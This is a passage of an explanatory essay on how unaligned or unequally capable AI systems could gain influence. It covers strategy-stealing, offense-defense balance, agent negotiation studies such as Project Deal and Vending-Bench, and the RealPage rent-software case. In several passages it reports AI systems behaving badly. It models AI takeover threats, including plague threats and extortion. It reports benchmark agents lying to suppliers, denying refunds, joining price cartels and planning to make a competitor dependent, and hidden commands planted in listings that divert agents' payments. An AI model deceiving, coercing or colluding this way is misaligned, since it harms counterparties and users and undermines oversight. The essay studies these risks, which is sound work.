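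To apply the argument to the real world, Christiano needed what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned one can make the same trades and pay the profits to someone else.

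### Influence in proportion to resources

If the assumption holds, long-run influence follows resources, and the measure that matters is the total share of influence held by aligned systems and the people they serve. Aligning a system with 5% of the world's influence adds five percentage points to that total, however capable the system is. Aligning a highly capable system with 0.1% adds 0.1 points, so capability matters only if it helps a system gain a larger share.

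The weighted sum applies here too, and it has no threshold. If unaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources, humans lose about 1% of the future. Safety researchers can therefore leave small systems alone as long as there are not too many of them. A thousand neglected systems with 0.05% each, for example, would hold half of all influence.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the post that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their 99%. He found it harder to see how the world would get into that position. He worried that developers would fail to solve alignment and deploy their systems anyway, and that unaligned AI would then end up with most of the resources. Christiano had a related worry, that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at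 the time. In both cases people would give the unaligned minority its share, so it would not have to win any contest.

### Strategies the majority cannot copy

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Six of them directly concern how a very small share could become a large one.

He considered failed alignment the most important. If people can build smart AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, then building a really smart AI is a good plan for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, but useless for everyone else. The 99% in the thought experiment would be humans without aligned AI, or humans whose AI only appeared aligned. The thought experiment assumes this problem away, so it can't be evidence that the problem is small.

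The second failure is human fragility. People need food, air and functioning ecosystems, and an aligned AI has to keep them alive, if only to find out what they want. An AI that doesn't care whether people survive can threaten to release an engineered plague. Christiano noted that machines might instead be more fragile than people, because they depend on complex infrastructure. He thought that in the extreme case people could be put into storage and revived later, though he was almost certain this would never be necessary. He saw a similar weakness in persuasion. If an AI's goal is whatever a certain person wants, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind.

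Threats also matter in bargaining. Christiano imagined the minority threatening to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, a strategy the majority cannot copy. He had no firm view on how serious this was but could imagine it being "a big deal". Such a threat violates the first condition of Taylor's model, that the prize is fixed.

Suppose the AI threatens a majority that cares only about its expected resources. If the majority agrees to an even split, it loses 49 of its 99 percentage points. If it refuses and the AI carries out the threat, it loses all 99. It therefore does better to give in only if it thinks the chance of the AI carrying out the threat is above 49/99, or about a half. If the AI asks for only 10% of the total, the majority loses 9 points by giving in, and a chance of just over 9% is enough. The smaller demand therefore needs a much less credible threat and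 would still multiply the AI's share by ten. This calculation leaves out the main reason to refuse, which is that giving in once invites further demands.

Christiano was less worried about recklessness. An agent that does not mind if the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents must avoid. He thought this was probably not a major problem, because causing extinction on purpose seemed much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people want extinction than would risk it, but he did not think the gap was large enough to make accidental extinction the greater concern. He added that this depends on the technology available and that he could easily be wrong.

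A newer proposal is to remove this advantage through training. The Forethought paper *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for AI systems that value each additional unit of resources less, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to be misaligned, it might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. For example, if its satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, a 10% chance of owning everything is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 1%. An AI that already held 1% would have no reason to gamble at worse odds. However, developers would have to successfully train this attitude into a system whose other goals they had failed to control.

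The fifth failure is that unaligned AIs may coordinate better than humans. Several AIs with goals that are easy to state might merge into one efficient coalition, while humans fail to form 99 equally efficient ones. Christiano did not expect this to be a big problem, because people could divide jointly earned resources fairly, keep the power to veto certain uses by vote, or hold a lottery that concentrates influence in one group's hands. However, these remedies work best among people who already trust one another.

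The last of the six is unequal concern for the long run. Humans want to enjoy their resources now, whereas an AI might put everything into the future. Christiano expected the effect to be small, but he was not confident.

He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. Most of the 23 readers who recorded a probability next to the post doubted this, and half put it at 28% or lower. Kokotajlo gave 21% and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written his own analysis of the problem, gave 20%. These readers chose to answer, so the figures show that people who know the claim well disagree about it, but are weak evidence of whether it is true.

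Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the eleven failures, raised an objection that applies across the list. An aligned AI that respects its user's wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, including the common one of not understanding a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Such an AI would lose to one that simply pursued its goal. Christiano replied that the user would give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence and leave the user in control of it, and the AI would use its own understanding to carry it out. That answers the objection if people do give such broad instructions, but the objection becomes stronger the more they insist on approving each step.

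### How quickly 1% can grow

Unequal concern for the future is the easiest failure to put into numbers. The AI spends its entire 1% on the long run. If humans spend a tenth of their resources on it, they contribute 9.9%, and the AI's share of everything spent on the long run is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

The unaligned AI's influence is nine times its share of resources, but humans still have more than 90% of the influence. The AI would have as much influence as humans only if they spent as little as about 1% of their resources on the future.

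Christiano called this a one-time advantage, and whether he is right depends on how people save. If humans set aside a tenth of their wealth once, and that fund grows as fast as the AI's wealth, the AI's share stays at 9%. But if humans consume nine tenths of their income every year while the AI reinvests all of its own, the AI's share keeps rising. If both earn 11% a year, for example, the AI's wealth grows by 11% a year and human wealth by 1.1%. Christiano suggested that the majority could win back some of the advantage by taxing savers.

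If the minority's resources keep growing faster than the majority's, the minority will hold half of the total once the ratio of its resources to the majority's rises from 1/99 to 1. If the ratio doubles every year, this takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6 years. If the minority's continuous growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than the majority's, it takes ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 years.

| Minority's starting share | Ratio doubles every year | 10 points faster growth | 1 point faster growth |
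|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 69 years | 691 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 46 years | 460 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 22 years | 220 years |

The starting share matters much less than the growth advantage. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% delays the outcome by about three years in the first column and 23 in the second, whereas cutting the growth advantage from ten points to one delays it by four centuries. A small unaligned system that grows quickly is therefore a better target for safety work than a large one that does not grow. This supports a version of the argument for putting the most capable agents first if capability drives growth, but a system may also grow quickly because its owner places few limits on it or because it ignores rules that others obey.

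If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, no growth gap can last, because the majority would copy whatever made the minority grow. The calculation shows how much the majority could lose if the assumption failed by a small but lasting amount. It also assumes that the majority does nothing to stop the minority for 46 years. In his closing remark, Christiano wrote that a large coalition of humans has more options than copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Governments already stop criminals, and the police seldom need to copy criminals' methods to do so.

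### Whether attack is easier than defence

Premise 4 of the argument for aligning the strongest systems first is that aligned strong systems can restrain weaker misaligned ones. To stop the minority, the majority must notice the danger, agree on a response, and win with losses it can bear. Whether it can win that way depends on the balance between attack and defence.

A crude measure of this balance is *R*, the number of dollars defenders must spend to stay safe from each dollar of attack. With 99% of the world's resources, the majority can keep up as long as *R* is below 99. If it spends only a tenth of its resources on defence, the limit falls to about 10. If the minority grows to a tenth of the total, the limit is 9 even if the majority spends everything it has.

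Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is about whether people with well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly everything people can) could protect everyone else from AGIs that escape control. Nuclear weapons are a large part of the difficulty. Seth Herd, who recommended the essay in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, described these weapons as a gun that humanity points at its own head. An AI with few resources might not have to build an arsenal if it could seize or trigger an existing one.

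Earlier that year, Byrnes had given reasons for expecting the attacker to have the advantage, in the first post of a series on brain-like AGI. In a passage Max Ra quoted in a comment, he described "asymmetric advantages" that an out-of-control AGI has over a good one. It can steal, lie, spread disinformation, and start wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also doesn't need to coordinate many human actors who disagree with one another. These are Christiano's failures of fragility and coordination, but Christiano treats most of them as exceptions to a useful rule, while Byrnes treats them as the normal case, which would explain Byrnes's 20%.

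Having many targets also favours attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, where an attacker needs to breach only one of the many weak points that defenders must protect. The weakest-link rule therefore applies. If a defence stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

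Whether one success is enough depends on the domain. A thief who empties one bank account has not gained control of the banking system, but a single release of a contagious pathogen could reach everyone. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, people who work on biosecurity often think attackers currently have the advantage in their field, and hope that new technology can change this. The idea of an offense-defense balance is popular partly because of a misunderstanding, according to the same essay, so *R* is better used as a rough guide than as a forecast of who wins.

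Technology has sometimes shifted the balance far towards defence. A comment on *The offense defense balance rarely changes* cites public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Experts widely assumed this was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s, and most online commerce now depends on it. The commenter adds that without it, people would have put far less of the economy online, and the smaller internet would still have looked mostly safe. A good security record may therefore mean only that people have kept valuable things away from places they could not defend.

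Military history gives defenders another reason for optimism, because states have rarely kept a weapon to themselves. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that rivals eventually copy an attacker's technology, so other potential victims soon learn what to expect, even from a successful surprise attack. This copying is a form of strategy stealing, but the same essay explains why pessimists doubt that it would work against AI. If an AI made the air unbreathable, people would have to live in sealed environments at enormous expense, while the AI would need no such protection. Humans who copied the weapon would threaten only themselves, so *R* could well be above 99 in this case.

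The attacker also chooses where to fight. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that a pre-emptive strike against anyone who might build a hostile AI is necessary only if realistic defence is impossible. If attacks with microscopic machines, the paper's example, turned out to be easy to defend against, they would no longer justify striking first, but a hostile superintelligence would then choose another weapon. Defenders therefore need a tolerable value of *R* in every domain that a capable attacker could use, not just a good average.

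Premise 4 therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence. If defence is easy, aligned systems can tolerate unaligned ones, block what they attempt and repair the damage. Aligning the strongest systems then protects everyone, including people who run badly aligned ones. If attack is easy and one success is irreversible, the majority has to stop hostile systems before they act. Safety researchers and governments would then have to deal with every system capable of such an attack, and aligning the best system would help mainly with finding the others.

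*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the possibility that defensive AI will shift key domains decisively towards defence, which would make the world less dependent on international agreements such as pauses in development. For instance, an aligned system could find and repair software flaws before anyone exploited them, though this would help only if enough people installed the repairs.

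### Constraining competition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest recent reply to Christiano in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways", even if researchers solve alignment in the technical sense. He separates two disadvantages that an aligned system might have. The first is the extra work of getting an AI to pursue good goals at all, which better research could remove. The second comes from the goals themselves, because an agent that refuses to lie, steal or cause suffering has fewer strategies available, however skilfully its developers trained it.

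Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he likened to a locust. A paperclip maximiser wants resources left at the end to make paperclips, so it would rather avoid a wasteful race, and good agents could bargain with it. The locust isn't saving resources for anything, so it might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It would turn down any deal to slow down, because coordination solves problems that hurt everyone, and the locust wants to burn resources.

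A lasting advantage of even one percentage point decides the outcome if competition goes on long enough, as the last column of the table shows. But Carlsmith was discussing the very distant future, and he acknowledged that the result depends on physics outside his expertise, including whether defenders have the advantage in space. If a galaxy's first occupants can hold it with few resources, the locust gains much less from its speed.

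He also questioned whether competitiveness is a single quantity. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and each of three rivals may be able to beat one of the others. If so, "the most capable agents" may have no single meaning in a conflict. The system that scores highest on general tests could be the wrong choice to defend against a system that specialises in biology or hacking.

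Carlsmith's remedy is a stricter version of Christiano's majority, in which people prevent or limit some kinds of competition. For example, they might forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like goals or to build up military power beyond a certain point. A majority strong enough to stop every dangerous minority could also stop harmless ones. Carlsmith thinks the best futures require a good deal of this restriction, but the prospect frightens him because it takes great foresight and control and could end in totalitarian rule or in a world where nothing new can grow.

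*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful view of leaving rivals in place. It studies a user who deals with several AI systems, each misaligned in its own way. If the user's preferences are roughly a weighted average of the systems' preferences, competition among the systems can serve the user well even though none of them is aligned. Adding more varied models makes this condition easier to meet. Counting only the aligned share would then understate how well people could do.

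But this kind of competition works only if the systems have different faults. That is less likely among the most capable systems, given the evidence that more capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Competition also works only while the systems need the user's business, because an AI that can take what it wants by force has no reason to compete for it.

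## Project Deal: stronger and weaker agents in the same market

An AI system can also gain influence without threatening anyone, by getting slightly better terms than other systems in ordinary trades. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this kind of advantage with real people and real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for 69 Claude agents, which posted listings, haggled in plain language and closed deals with one another on Slack, an office messaging service. No human could step in until people met to hand over the goods.

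Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four runs was real, an all-Opus one, and participants did not know which until they had answered a survey about all four. Random assignment made the model the only systematic difference between participants with stronger and weaker agents. In other markets, people who pay for better agents may also have better goods or more experience.

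In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The table compares Opus with Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
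| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The mean price was $20.05, so a stronger agent was worth about 13% of that to a seller and 12% to a buyer. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

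These price differences may overstate Opus's skill at bargaining. Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. A comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other gave a gap of $3.64, which suggests that the effect is real even if its size is uncertain.

The two price effects almost cancel, so replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal would raise the price by only 23 cents. The stronger model therefore had little effect on overall prices in this market, but a considerable effect on who gained from each trade.

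People hardly seemed to notice the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. They may not have seen the disadvantage, or a few dollars may have mattered less to them than getting a snowboard they liked, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

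Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with self-selected participants. They were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and both models came from the same company. A market where firms compete for profit could produce a larger gap, or a smaller one if everyone chooses their agents more carefully.

### Whether general capability explains the edge

An earlier study also found that stronger models got better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, weaker models earned 9.5% less on average when they sold to DeepSeek-R1 and paid about 2% more when they bought from it. Weaker buyers thus lost much less than weaker sellers, whereas the two losses were similar in Project Deal.

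The pattern is less dependable when models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models realised more of the possible gain and almost never agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, which happened in 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest group. But capability did not reliably predict which side got more of the gain. Alibaba's best model, from its Qwen family, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' best models, while Google's best kept 48%. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one took more, as in Project Deal.

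The two studies seem to disagree about instructions. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher initial asking prices. Liang and Xu found that the patience they assigned to each agent accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of gains that their design could explain. Patience was a number, known to both sides, that set how much an agent would lose from delay, whereas an aggressive style is partly a matter of tone. A firm that can give its agent more time may gain more from that than from buying a better model.

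Training for the task can also outweigh general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a simulated seller that refused to make concessions. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain reached a deal 40% of the time, compared with 6.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest closed model in the comparison.

Some of the best negotiators may not be language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models alongside programs built for bargaining in a simulated freight market. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They were fairly small models running on one workstation, so a frontier model might do better. No program led in every market. One found a partner for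 62% of its negotiations in a balanced market but only 16% when customers were scarce.

A safety team that ranked systems by general tests could therefore miss the ones that gain most in a particular market. The ranking may also change quickly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language models can mostly work out what the other side wants but fail to use this to plan their concessions over several turns. The first developer to fix this weakness could have an edge well above 12%.

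### Search, speed and manipulation

In a larger market, an agent has to find sellers and choose between offers before price matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent acting for each. When customers' agents received the three best matches, some leading models of the time came close to the highest total benefit customers could have obtained. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The company that designs the search could therefore affect customers as much as the choice of model does.

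Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of trials and hardly ever taking the third. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times, so a business with a quick but mediocre agent could beat one with better food and a slower agent. However, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which compared 13 models, found that once two agents were bargaining, models that closed deals quickly tended to get less out of them.

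Capability helped most against dishonest sellers. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses invent awards and customer reviews, or hide commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. The hidden commands often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business. Crude tricks that any seller can use may be a greater danger to people with weak agents than a slightly worse price from a more capable opponent.

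### From an edge to dominance

Participants in Project Deal averaged 5.7 deals per run, so better prices were worth less than $15 to each person with an Opus agent. A gain this small can lead to dominance only if the winner trades many times and reinvests the proceeds.

Suppose two traders start with $100 each and put all their money into every trade. In each trade, the trader with the better agent gets back 12% more per dollar than the other. After *n* trades, that trader has 1.12ⁿ times as much money as the other.

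| Trades | Ratio of wealth | Stronger trader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 53% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 9.6 | 91% |
| 41 | 104 | 99% |

This is the same calculation as the one for the growth of an unaligned minority, but with trades instead of years. Most of the effect comes from reinvestment. If the stronger trader gained $2.40 on each of 41 trades and set the money aside instead of reinvesting it, it would end up only $98 ahead, with two thirds of the total.

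Few traders risk all their wealth on every trade. If both put in only a tenth of it each time, the stronger one needs about 385 trades to reach 99%. A person selling old furniture will never make that many trades, but a firm's purchasing agent might make them in a day.

Equal access to the better agent helps the weaker trader much more if it comes early. If the weaker trader bought that agent after 10 trades, the other trader would lose its edge but still have 3.1 times as much money, and that ratio would last. If the purchase came after 20 trades, the lasting ratio would be 9.6.

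Access to better agents can be unequal even if everyone pays the same price. Suppose the better agent costs $20 a month and saves 12% on every purchase. Upgrading saves money only for someone who spends more than $167 a month through the agent. Someone who spends $100 a month would lose $8, while a firm that spends $1 million would gain almost $120,000. People also need to know that their current agent is costing them money, and the survey answers in Project Deal suggest that many would not find out on their own.

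Other forces limit the process. The weaker trader can refuse any offer that is worse than what it could get elsewhere, so competition among strong agents limits the advantage each can gain over it. A trader that already owns 99% of everything also has few people left to trade with on favourable terms. Even as the weaker trader's share falls, it may grow richer in absolute terms.

The Vending-Bench test combines repetition with reinvestment. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and manages its stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs, which developed the test, also has a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports final balances from a July 2026 round of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Anthropic's Claude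 Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

These balances are 42%, 40% and 18% of the total. The concentration index is 0.37, slightly above the 0.33 that three equal businesses would have, so after a year of competition one model was well behind but none was dominant. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance when models ran the business alone, but it came second against rivals. A single round is weak evidence about either the concentration or the ranking.

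Agents can also use a lead to gain control over others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. If such a plan worked, the advantage could outlast the capability gap behind it, because the competitor would still need its supplier after buying a better model.

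Better behaviour may cost an agent money in this setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models and showed no sign of the deception they had used, although it still joined price cartels. This fits Carlsmith's point that refusing to lie leaves an agent fewer strategies. As a counter-example, Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That account relies on Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. If both reports are right, honesty costs an agent money, but a sufficiently capable agent can make up the loss.

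### Who gets the better agent

Aligning Opus more closely with its users would not have helped the people with Haiku agents. Opus was already trying to do what its users wanted, including getting a good price, and the other side lost money because Opus did this well. Any remedy therefore has to address who can use which agents and on what terms.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as gaps in power and outcomes that result from unequal access to agents. It distinguishes whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Project Deal varied only quality. But a firm with a thousand mediocre agents could approach every seller in a city at once, which one excellent agent might not manage. Sharp and colleagues add that extra agents help much less if they are all alike. They also expect people with few other resources to depend more on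 their agents, so poor service would hurt these people most.

Several mechanisms could widen the gaps. Large firms have data that can improve their agents, and better agents attract customers who supply more data. Companies could use agents to hide information or pressure customers at a scale that no human sales team could match. Developers have reasons to reserve their agents' best planning and tools for customers who pay more. If governments redesign public services around agents, citizens without an agent could find those services harder to use.

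Agents could also narrow existing gaps. A cheap agent could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and bargain for people who currently accept whatever a company charges. It could also fill in benefit forms, which burden people with low incomes most. Small firms could use agents to take on work that used to require a large staff. Some studies have found that AI helps less experienced workers most, but the workers in those studies used AI as a tool, so Sharp and colleagues doubt that the finding will hold once agents carry out whole jobs.

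The advantage of stronger agents depends largely on whether paying for higher quality continues to bring better results. Sharp and colleagues think a cheap agent may become good enough for most everyday uses. If a cheap agent's results came within 1% of the best agent's, the stronger trader in the first example would need about 460 trades, instead of 41, to reach 99% of the wealth.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that others have proposed. One is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. In Project Deal this would have removed most of the price disadvantage, since two Haiku agents would have agreed on nearly the same price as two Opus agents. But people with weak agents, who already completed fewer deals, would have had fewer trading partners. Equal capability also would not guarantee equal terms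 between models from different companies, as the poor results of Alibaba's best model show.

The other remedy is to give everyone a basic agent. Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility of a public one with a legal duty to act only in its user's interest. A stronger agent's advantage depends on how much more capable it is than the other side's agent, so the basic agent would have to improve about as fast as the best commercial models. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that online platforms already have great power over their users and that agents could do much to reduce it, so even an unequal market of agents might be fairer than the present one. However, if most people relied on the same basic agent, its supplier would be involved in most of their deals.

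## One supplier behind many firms: rents, hiring and the market for models

In some markets, many firms already use software from the same supplier, and that software need not be very capable. When many firms leave the same decision to one system, it can move a price or keep a person out of work, even if each firm is small. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar systems, which makes their errors coincide.

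### RealPage and the price of a flat

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases and got back recommendations based on one another's data. The amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes the method in detail. RealPage later settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the description remains an allegation.

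According to the complaint, landlords' systems sent RealPage the rents, discounts and lengths of signed leases every night, along with applications and future vacancies. The newer of its two main programs, AI Revenue Management, used millions of such leases to estimate how supply and demand behave, and applied the same estimates to every client in the country. For each building, the program then

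- picked out nearby buildings with similar flats and rents, and worked out the range of rents their tenants actually paid;
- forecast how many flats the landlord would let, and compared the forecast with the lettings so far;
- estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent;
- recommended a new rent the next morning.

Several of these steps pushed rents upwards. The program never recommended a rent below the bottom of the local range, but it could recommend one above the top. It raised the rent on leases that would end when many other flats were due to become empty, but never lowered it on leases that would end when few were. If rents at similar buildings rose, it recommended an increase even to a landlord whose own supply and demand were in balance. The leases that landlord then signed at the higher rent were used to calculate the neighbours' next recommendations.

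RealPage also made its recommendations hard to refuse. A property manager could accept a day's recommendations all at once, but had to give a business reason for each one she rejected. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the matter went to the manager's supervisor. The company urged landlords to turn on automatic acceptance, which by default let rents move by up to 3% a day and 8% a week without anyone's approval.

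Even so, landlords often departed from the exact figure. Between January 2017 and June 2023, they set rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation only 40 to 50% of the time. More than 85% of final prices were within 5%, or $75 on a rent of $1,500. The 85% figure overstates the software's influence, because a landlord who ignored it but knew the area would often come that close too. But the program also adjusted the prices of individual flats after the manager had made her choice, so rivals' data could affect the rent even when she had rejected the recommendation.

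A rent increase that loses money for a landlord acting alone can make money if the neighbours raise their rents too, which is why it matters that they use the same software. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month and considers adding $50. If no other landlord raises the rent and five tenants move next door, monthly income falls from $150,000 to $147,250. If the neighbours also add $50, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so perhaps only one leaves and income rises to $153,450. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

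RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for rent-pricing software. Its share of rents was much smaller because many landlords don't use such software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. That is still a very large influence share for one system, and the actual effect is larger if other landlords follow the market.

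RealPage got this share without a highly capable system. The Justice Department compared the program's estimates to the coefficients of a regression, a standard statistical method, and the program could do little except price flats. RealPage said it had no true competitors "mainly because our data is based on real lease transaction data". It collected data from more than 16 million flats, although its two main programs priced only about 3 million. A rival with a better algorithm but no lease data would have started far behind, and each landlord who joined made RealPage's data more useful to the next.

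### What happened to rents, and to the case

Economists disagree about how much this cost renters. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster than others in booms and cut them faster in busts. That is consistent with software that only helps landlords read the market better, and it seems to conflict with RealPage's claim that its software restrained landlords from cutting rents in a weak market. But when they compared models of how landlords set prices, a model in which the software's users coordinated explained the data better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. They estimated the extra cost to renters at about $25 a month per flat.

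In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the average cost at about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all of 2023. The Council served the administration that had sued RealPage four months earlier. This estimate and the earlier one both depend on a model of what rents would have been otherwise, and the nearly threefold gap between them is a fair indication of the uncertainty.

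The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement includes no financial penalty (Baker McKenzie, 2025). RealPage may no longer use landlords' confidential data to calculate a competitor's rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. A monitor will check compliance for three years (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*).

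North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement. In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The total is less than a tenth of the Council's estimate for 2023 alone.

Critics think the federal settlement is too weak. One told Common Dreams that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy" (*'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem. The terms restrict what data the software can use and how it treats price cuts, but RealPage can still supply most of the market. The settlement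 therefore relies on the assumption that a common supplier does little harm without recent shared data. That is plausible, because the recommendations can no longer react to a neighbour's latest leases, but it is too early to know from rents whether it is true.

### Why firms can lose by sharing a better algorithm

Landlords gained at their tenants' expense by moving rents together, but firms that share a hiring system can all lose. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model in which two firms hire from the same applicants and each chooses between its own assessment and a shared algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own assessment, the firms can hire worse employees when both adopt it.

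A small example shows how this happens. Three people apply for jobs, and one of them is outstanding. Two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each. A firm's own assessment ranks the three correctly 60% of the time and otherwise puts them in a random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time, but when it fails, both firms see the same wrong ranking. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

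| | Rival uses its own assessment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own assessment | 47.3% | 44.7% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 51.3% | 45.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, down from 47.3% when both made their own assessments. The chance that neither firm hires this applicant rises from 5.3% to 10%. This happens because a second firm using the same algorithm repeats the first one's mistake, which it would often have corrected by making its own assessment.

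In this example, the loss disappears once the shared algorithm ranks the applicants correctly 84% of the time. But a firm has a reason to switch to the algorithm long before it is that accurate, and neither firm can avoid the loss by switching back alone.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

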